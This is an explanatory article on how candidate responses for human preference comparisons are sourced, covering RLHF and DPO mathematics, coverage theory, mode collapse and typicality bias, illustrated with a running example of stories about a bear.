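# Choosing which responses human raters compare: candidates from base models, several model families and human writers

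## How human comparisons train a model, and where the compared responses come from

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which people compare responses to the same prompt and developers adjust the model towards the responses those people chose. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use preference training for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a story holds the reader's attention or an explanation has the right tone.

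Human raters compare two responses to a prompt, sometimes more. The source of these responses, chosen beforehand, may be the model in training, an earlier version of it, another company's model or a human writer. Each response is called a candidate response, and the responses shown together for one prompt form a candidate set. Raters can express a preference only for something in the set, so the choice of source limits what preference data can reward. This limit most affects good but unusual responses, which a careless choice of source is likely to leave out.

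### One prompt and the models that could answer it

One prompt can illustrate the whole process: "Write a short story about a bear." *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to demonstrate a method for getting more varied text from a model. Suppose the prompt gets two responses, both well made. In one, a lonely bear meets a rabbit, shares his honey and makes a friend. The other consists of incident reports from six summers at a campground, and the reader works out from the dry entries that the bear is getting old. Suppose also that models write the friendship story all the time and the incident reports almost never.

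A model's response to a prompt depends on how much training the model has had. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of documents. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Asked for a bear story, an instruction-tuned model writes one, while a base model might write one or might continue with a list of more homework assignments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, September 2026 version) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through instruction tuning and preference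 training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. Almost any policy gives both bear stories some probability, but the amount varies between policies.

A model writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. If $p(i)$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, then sampling at temperature $T$ uses

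$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Suppose the model gives one next word a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. At $T = 2$ the split becomes 67 to 33, and at $T = 0.5$ it becomes 94 to 6. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely word.

Candidates are on-policy if the current version of the policy wrote them and off-policy if they came from anything else, such as another model, an older version of the policy or a person. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data tend to use "on-policy" more loosely, for any text from the current family of models, including text from the checkpoint (the saved version) that preference training started from.

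### From the rater's choice to a changed policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a base model on good examples. They have that model answer each prompt twice, show both answers to human raters, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, used in place of a human rater's judgment. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding one layer that produces the score. They then train the policy to write responses that score well.

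To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two responses to the prompt $x$, and $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$ are hidden scores for how good they are. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater picks each response half the time. If one response scores one point higher, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time.

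Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to recorded choices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Say the rater picks the incident reports, while the reward model had put them a point below the friendship story. The reward model had then given only a 27% chance to what actually happened, the loss on this pair is high, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

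The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to the bear prompt wouldn't change it. A comparison therefore shows only that a rater preferred one story to another, not that the preferred story is good. Lambert makes the related point that even when every candidate in a set is wrong, training still uses the least bad one as its positive example.

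With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi_\theta$ on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

During this phase the policy generates thousands of new bear stories across many prompts, and the reward model scores them without any human reading them. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops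 it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In the bear example, suppose the reference model is a thousand times as likely to write a friendship story as a set of incident reports, and that every story of a kind earns the same reward. If the two kinds earn equal rewards, the best policy keeps the thousand-to-one ratio. To become equally likely, the incident reports need a reward that is $\beta \ln 1000$ higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, with $\beta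 = 0.05$ in the main runs. At that setting the difference is 0.35 points, which corresponds to raters preferring the incident reports 59% of the time. With $\beta$ ten times larger, raters would have to prefer them 97% of the time. In theory, a rare kind of story can therefore become common if the reward model estimates its advantage correctly.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Their derivation starts from the exact solution above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

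$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

so any reward can be written in terms of the policy that is best for it. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both candidates, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

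The loss rewards the policy for raising the probability of the chosen story, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Each training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Because the loss rewards the gap between them, both probabilities can fall. Lambert points out that this often happens in practice, with the rejected one falling further, and that the freed probability then goes to text that no rater compared.

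In reinforcement learning, the reward model learns from the candidates, and the policy then generates its own responses during training. Under DPO, the policy generates no new responses during training, and the loss acts directly only on the probabilities of the candidates. The original DPO recipe therefore samples both candidates from the reference model. When a developer reuses someone else's dataset and has no access to the model that produced it, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses, so that it at least resembles the source of the data.

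### When the candidates are nearly the same

Models trained this way tend to undergo mode collapse, in which their outputs narrow to a few similar responses. Asked twenty times for a story about a bear, such a model might write twenty stories about friendship. One suspected cause is typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer more conventional text when quality is equal. Zhang and colleagues measured this bias in existing preference data and argue that it would narrow a model's output even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect. When many responses are equally good, as with stories and jokes, the bias leads raters to consistently favour the more conventional ones.

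When a collapsed policy supplies both candidates, the rater may have to choose between a story about a bear who befriends a rabbit and one about a bear who befriends a fox. Lambert prints a real example, a pair of ChatGPT responses so close in content that the choice between them could hardly be more than noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that when their researchers independently compared two high-temperature samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These were the hardest pairs the team had. Agreement rose to about 80% when one candidate came from a supervised model and the other was a human-written summary. Part of that rise presumably reflects a larger gap in quality, since readers could also disagree about two very different stories of equal merit.

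Developers also tend to drop weak preferences from the data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind an early Anthropic dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept a comparison only if the rater had expressed more than the faintest preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which describes an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) excluded pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie from reward-model training. A developer who shows raters near-duplicates therefore pays for many judgments that are later discarded. The near-duplicates that remain have little effect under DPO, because wherever two responses open with the same words, the increase in those words' probability from one response exactly cancels the decrease from the other, and identical responses would produce no update at all.

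### Where existing datasets got their candidates

The summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues is old now, but it came from a wider mix of sources than much later data. Raters compared samples from the current policy and earlier ones, the highest-scoring of up to 512 samples, and summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. According to the paper's listing, roughly 28,000 of the 64,832 comparisons had a human-written summary on one side. The mix didn't follow a design, and the team chose which policies to sample from according to "what seemed best at the time".

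Bai and colleagues worked almost entirely with 52-billion-parameter models, all of one lineage. The first batch of data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness, used a single model that behaved much like a base model prompted with sample dialogues. For the next 54,000 comparisons, the system generated several responses, most often 16, and a reward model picked which ones the raters saw. The last 22,000 used policies that the team retrained about once a week. The team ran several of these at once, hoping this would "(perhaps) improve data diversity". *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dataset as single-model rather than multi-model. That is fair for the first batch, but the later responses are better described as coming from successive relatives of one model, which differ more in skill than in background.

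Researchers began comparing responses from pools of unrelated models in 2023. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assembled 17 models for *UltraFeedback* and drew four at random for each prompt, expressly to avoid "sameness" among the responses. They also varied the instructions each model received before answering. But GPT-4 judged the responses, so UltraFeedback records a machine's preferences rather than people's.

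Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and vote between the responses of two anonymous models, uses human comparisons to rank models rather than to train them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted more than 50 models and about 240,000 votes by January 2024. The votes had passed 3 million by spring 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The platform picks the pair and favours models of similar strength, because their order is most uncertain. This is sensible for ranking, but it doesn't ensure that the two responses differ in kind. Two closely matched models asked for a story about a bear may both have it meet a rabbit. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, with sampling weights that change as models are added and removed, and with buttons for "tie" and "both are bad" beside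 the two votes.

HelpSteer3-Preference used paid human raters to compare responses from a pool of 17 models. Each prompt went to two different models, and three to five people judged each pair of responses. The pool consisted of models that were popular in August 2024 and had licences allowing commercial use, so availability shaped it as much as variety did. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best for each pair and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They took large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This filter could remove a story told in incident reports, for example, because some readers would love it and others would find it baffling.

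| Dataset | Paper | Candidates for one prompt | Judge | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (history) | Stiennon and colleagues | Two, from current and earlier policies, top-scoring picks and human-written summaries | Hired raters | 64,832 comparisons |
| Anthropic's HH data, 2022 (history) | Bai and colleagues | Two, from the same model or from close relatives | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons |
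| UltraFeedback, 2023 (history) | Cui and colleagues | Four, from models drawn at random out of 17 | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 255,864 responses |
| Chatbot Arena, since 2023 | Chiang and colleagues | Two, from different models out of more than 50 | Website visitors | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Two, from different models out of 17 | Three to five paid raters per pair | 40,476 pairs |

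These datasets have moved from drawing responses from one model family to drawing them from many, but untuned base models are rare in all of them. Nearly all the models had already been tuned for chat or instructions, which had caused some of the narrowing in responses that a varied pool is supposed to offset.

Open work since then has kept using pools, mostly with AI judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 models from 12 families, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Lambert reports that, among openly documented models, Tülu 3 (2024) mixed responses from the model in training into a larger pool. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 (both 2025) dropped the pool and took every chosen response from one large Qwen model and every rejected response from a very small one. Little is known about how the leading companies find candidates for their human raters in 2026. Lambert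 considers the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the field, and knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers gathered it.

His account of buying such data suggests that scheduling often determines which responses raters see. A small contract, worth around half a million dollars, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead, so a team that falls behind cannot wait for a better model. It keeps collecting comparisons between responses from whatever version it has running, even if it has little confidence in that version.

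## Why responses that raters never see cannot be reliably rewarded

A rare kind of response seldom turns up in a candidate set, and a simple count shows how seldom. Suppose a model writes a bear story as a collection of documents, like the campground incident reports, with probability $p$, and developers draw both candidates from this model independently. The pair sets the unusual kind against everything else only when exactly one of the two candidates belongs to it. The probability of that is

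$$2p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.01$, 10,000 pairs contain about 198 such comparisons. At $p = 0.0001$, they contain about 2, with a 14% chance of none. If the developers switch to a source that writes such stories a fifth of the time, the number rises to 3,200.

The two candidates can also come from different sources. If one source writes the unusual kind of story with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the chance that exactly one candidate is of that kind is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Pairing a model that writes it once in 10,000 stories with a source that writes it once in five gives about 2,000 such comparisons per 10,000 pairs, so drawing just one of the two candidates from the better source provides most of the benefit.

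The number of comparisons needed depends on how strongly raters prefer one kind of response. Suppose they would choose the incident reports 59% of the time. With 198 comparisons, the observed rate would usually fall between 52% and 66%, which is just enough to distinguish it from a coin toss. With 3,200, it would usually fall between 57% and 61%. With only two, the incident reports would lose both comparisons 17% of the time and split them 48% of the time, and a reward model could not reliably learn the preference from either result.

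These counts are also optimistic because they treat every comparison as evidence about the same thing. A dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference has one pair per prompt, so the 198 comparisons would come from 198 different prompts. They count as combined evidence only if the reward model treats a ghost story told in letters and a bear story told in incident reports as examples of the same kind.

### What training does with a learned difference

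Suppose the comparisons do reach the reward model. The best policy under the training objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, as the exact solution in the previous section showed. If the unusual kind has probability $p$ under the reference model and a learned reward advantage of $\Delta$ over everything else, its probability after ideal training is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

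If $p = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.5$ and the true advantage is 2 points, raters prefer the unusual kind 88% of the time. The factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is about 55, so the unusual kind's share of the trained model's bear stories, $p'$, would be about 36%. If the reward model has learned only half the advantage, the share is 7%. If it has learned none of it, the share stays at 1%, however much raters would have liked the stories.

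By the same formula, a wider candidate set cannot help much when the reference model almost never writes the kind of response that was added. If it writes incident reports once in a million stories, then even with the full 2-point advantage correctly learned, the trained model would write them about once in 18,000. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

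At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 485 million, so a weak penalty removes the limit in theory. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that the policy itself writes during training, and a policy that writes one story in a million as an incident report will probably finish training without having written one. Developers who want such stories would first have to change the starting model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples.

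### Coverage, and why DPO needs more of it

Coverage is the extent to which the distribution that produced the candidates gives probability to the responses one wants to learn about. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model. They assume that the reference model wrote the candidates, and they measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference model's:

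$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires one constant, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, to work for every possible policy. For any response, some policy produces it with certainty, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. If the reference model gives each token of a 300-token story a probability of one half, the whole story has a probability of about $10^{-90}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least about $10^{90}$.

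Local coverage requires the inequality to hold only for policies within a fixed KL divergence $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$ of the reference model. Because this excludes policies farther away, the local constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$ is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller.

A counterexample with three responses shows why DPO needs the global version. The reference model writes the first two responses and never the third. Song and colleagues suppose that the rewards implied by the DPO policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ up to a constant, are accurate on the data up to a small error. Lowering the implied rewards of both written responses by a small amount $\delta$ from their values under the best policy multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$. Because probabilities sum to one, the third response gets the rest. With $\delta = 0.05$, it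 gets 9.5% of the probability when $\beta = 0.5$ and 63% when $\beta = 0.05$.

The DPO loss is the same for this policy as for the best one, because it depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, which hasn't changed. But the policy is infinitely bad under the full objective, which includes a KL penalty that is infinite for any policy that writes something the reference model never writes. Real language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large rather than infinite. The error is still in the direction Lambert described, with probability moving to text that no rater compared, and nothing in the loss makes that text good.

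Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because the policy writes new responses during training and pays the KL penalty on what it actually writes. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. They then prove an upper bound on the shortfall of each method:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big).$$

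Here $J$ is the training objective computed with the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it, and each $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the rewards on the kind of responses that raters compared. The coverage constant multiplies the error, so if the constant is ten times larger, the squared error has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee.

The advantage of reinforcement learning in these bounds can be modest. With scores between −2 and 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, the permitted KL divergence is 8, which lets a policy put all its probability on a response that the reference model writes three times in 10,000. The local constant can therefore still be as high as about 3,000. Song and colleagues also leave open whether reinforcement learning needs local coverage or whether less would be enough.

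The difference between the methods also matters for unusual responses. In the three-response example, reinforcement learning gives the third response no probability, which is correct if the response is gibberish but a missed opportunity if it is the best story of the three. The KL penalty keeps the model from drifting into unknown text, but it doesn't help the model find good responses there.

To test the theory, Song and colleagues built a hybrid method, HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to existing preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no human labels. They trained two small Pythia models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarisation data and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The results below are averages over three runs.

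| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is large and fits the theory. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, whose runs varied by about 2.5 points either way. On general chat, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO still did worse at summarisation than published results for full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. The experiment is evidence that DPO drifts where its data are thin, but it isn't evidence about rare, good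 responses, because both methods used the same candidates.

### What a reward model can infer about unseen responses

The counterexample describes the worst case, in which knowing the rewards of two responses gives no information about the reward of the third. A neural network doesn't treat responses as unrelated. Suppose raters have compared stories told through documents with plainly told ones, but none of these stories were about bears. Suppose they have also compared stories about ageing with stories about friendship, but none of these were told through documents. A reward model that scores form and theme separately could score the incident reports correctly even if raters had never compared them with anything.

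Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and made the true reward a weighted sum of those features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning both still raised the best response's probability, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, they removed the features, so that each response had to be learned separately. DPO then raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, although their rewards could be anything.

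Generalisation therefore depends on which responses the training method treats as similar, and DPO appears to be at a disadvantage. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares separate reward models with the rewards that DPO-trained models imply, starting from the same language models and data. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one word more likely in a given place takes probability from the alternatives, including its synonyms.

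In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained separate reward models and models with implied rewards to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models scored 100% and the implied rewards about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implied rewards had learned to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. The results on UltraFeedback were less extreme. Both types lost accuracy on paraphrased or translated responses, but separate reward models usually did better. On mathematics and code, implied rewards did as well or better.

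A paraphrase is also an easier test than a story in an unfamiliar form, because it keeps the meaning of something raters have seen. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) generated four responses in distinct styles for each prompt and tested whether reward models could pick the one that suited a particular user's preference. The best of 24 reward models did so 49.27% of the time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random words damage a text, so this result is better evidence about unfamiliar input than about good, original writing. Together, the experiments suggest that reward models can apply part of what they learned to unseen responses, but not reliably enough to replace human comparisons.

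### How much data poor coverage costs

Later theory asks how many comparisons a learner needs when coverage is poor. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs written in advance by one fixed model. However clever the method, in the worst case its remaining error, measured as KL divergence from the best policy, shrinks no faster than

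$$\frac{C}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. The bound takes this form once $n$ is large enough. A coefficient ten times larger therefore means ten times as many pairs. If another language model supplied the responses, that model's coefficient takes the place of the starting model's.

The hard case in their proof looks much like mode collapse. The best policy spreads its probability almost evenly over many responses, while the model that writes the candidates strongly favours one. The coefficient grows in proportion to the ratio between that model's probability of writing the favourite and its probability of writing each of the others. If the model writes the friendship story a thousand times as often as any other good story, learning the value of the others is about a hundred times as hard as if it wrote the friendship story only ten times as often.

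Kim and colleagues define coverage by features rather than by individual texts. Their coefficient compares how much the features of a response vary under the best policy with how much they vary among the candidates. Candidates that are all told by the same kind of narrator teach nothing about narrators, even if no two of them share a sentence. By this definition, a developer can improve coverage without anticipating every good response, provided that the candidates differ in the qualities that matter. (Kim and colleagues also show that coverage can improve over successive rounds of on-policy training.)

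Conversely, Wu and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough for a simple procedure that fits a reward model to existing pairs and then uses the policy that is best under it. The number of pairs needed is proportional to a coefficient that compares how often the reference model would write each pair of responses with how often the pair occurs in the data. The ratios for the two responses in a pair multiply, so if a pool of outside models writes friendship stories a tenth as often as the reference model does, the coefficient is at least 100. A pool made up entirely of unusual writing would therefore also have poor coverage, because the reward model would have too little data on the ordinary responses that the policy starts from.

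This guarantee is weak when $\beta$ is small, because the required number also contains a factor of $e^{2/\beta + 1}$, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The factor is 148 at $\beta = 0.5$, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it exceeds $10^{17}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) come closest to an exact answer in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. They study a simpler setting, where the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons and treats every response as unrelated to the others. Their coefficient is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of a response and the reference model's, so the data need to cover only what the best policy would write. They show that the shortfall is proportional to this coefficient divided by the number of samples when the KL penalty is strong,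 and to the square root of that quantity when the penalty is weak. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

The algorithm that achieves this is pessimistic, in that it subtracts a penalty from each response's average observed reward, with a larger penalty for responses that have fewer samples. True rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, but a response that never appeared in the data gets an estimate of −1, lower than the worst possible reward. This is a sensible precaution, since an unknown response may be terrible, but it also gives the lowest score to an excellent response that nobody has sampled. Wu and colleagues show that pessimism isn't necessary. Their procedure uses the estimates as they are, and as the data grow, its error falls at the same rate, though with a worse constant.

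Human judgments cost much more than generated text, so it matters whether poor coverage increases the number of judgments needed or only the number of responses generated. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyze the two separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They describe the coverage coefficient informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before a good one appears by chance. A method that passively collects judgments on whatever the model writes can need about that many judgments, while methods that deliberately seek out informative responses can need far fewer. But they prove that any method that can obtain responses only by sampling from the model and trained variants of it must draw a number of samples at least of the order of the coverage coefficient or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, whichever is smaller, where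 $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Careful selection can thus save raters from reading 10,000 friendship stories, but the stories still have to be generated. The result does not apply to candidates from a human writer, or from an unrelated model that readily writes incident reports, and such sources have the most to offer as a way around this sampling requirement.

Most of these results measure success by the regularised objective, which puts little weight on anything the reference model rarely writes, so applying them to unusual responses requires care. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.01$ and a true advantage of 2 points, the best policy improves on the untrained reference model by 0.19 points. With $p = 0.0001$ it improves by 0.0025. A policy can therefore score nearly perfectly on this objective and never write the incident reports.

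### When raters prefer the familiar response

Good coverage brings an unusual response before raters, but they may still choose the other one because it is more conventional. Zhang and colleagues express this typicality bias as an extra term in the reward that raters' choices reveal:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

The first term is the response's real usefulness. The second measures how typical the response is by the logarithm of its probability under a base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful responses.

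Estimating $\alpha$ requires pairs of responses of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an older NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

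Zhang and colleagues fitted these numbers to the average log-probability per token, while the equation above uses the log-probability of the whole response. So an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that a response loses 0.57 reward points if its tokens are on average 2.7 times less likely than its rival's (a difference of 1 in natural logarithms). If the two responses were equally good, the less typical one would win 36% of the time, or 34% with the GLM estimate.

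Most of the pairs differed by less than that. For a gap of one standard deviation among the matched pairs, the odds favour the more typical response by 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, so the less typical one would win about 41% of the time. At two standard deviations, it would win about 33% of the time. The bias is moderate in any one comparison, so nobody reading a handful of judgments would notice a pattern.

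Training can turn this moderate bias into a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues substitute the biased reward into the exact solution. For two equally good responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, their result implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between the probabilities the reference model assigns to responses. If the exponent were 2, a response that was ten times as likely as an equally good one would become a hundred times as likely. Among equally good responses, the effect resembles lowering the temperature.

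For responses of 200 tokens, the corresponding coefficient on whole-response probability is 0.57 divided by 200, which gives an exponent of about 1.06 with $\beta = 0.05$. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would wrongly give 12.4. Even an exponent of 1.06 matters when the probabilities of whole texts differ by enormous factors.

Odds of 1.42 to 1 correspond to 0.35 reward points, which is how much a kind of story loses through the bias if it is one standard deviation less typical than its rivals. If a reward model learns this penalty in full and all else is equal, ideal training at $\beta = 0.5$ halves the relative probability of that kind of story. At $\beta = 0.05$, the setting that Stiennon and colleagues used, ideal training divides that relative probability by about 1,100. In the previous section, incident reports that were a thousand times rarer than friendship stories needed an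 advantage of 0.35 points at this setting to become equally common. If they are also one standard deviation less typical, they need a real advantage of about 0.7 points, which means that unbiased raters would have to prefer them 67% of the time.

It is unclear how much of $\alpha$ is bias. Two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and clumsy text is often less predictable, so some of the measured effect may be raters correctly rejecting bad writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Models don't assign their highest probabilities to human writing, so unpredictability isn't a defect in itself. But text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and the quality of generated text falls at both extremes of probability. HelpSteer also cannot show how large the bias is for fiction, where readers may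 value surprise.

Zhang and colleagues used five base models to check 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets. The preferred response was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. This shows that the pattern is widespread, but the check did not control for quality, and GPT-4 judged one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Narrowing can also happen without biased raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes fitting thousands of small GPT models to samples from an artificial language whose true probabilities were known. No human preferences were involved, yet models that started out concentrated on common outputs and then trained on the smallest samples offered fewer effective choices than the language itself.

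If the bias is real, a reward model can learn it more easily from more varied candidates. Two friendship stories are about equally typical, so comparing them gives little evidence of whether raters prefer familiar writing. Comparing a friendship story with a set of incident reports gives much more. Suppose the two kinds are equally good, the incident reports are one standard deviation less typical, and the developers have collected the 3,200 comparisons from the start of this section. The incident reports would win about 1,320 and lose about 1,880. That gap is far too large to be chance, so a reward model would learn to give incident reports lower scores, and more comparisons of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for doing so.

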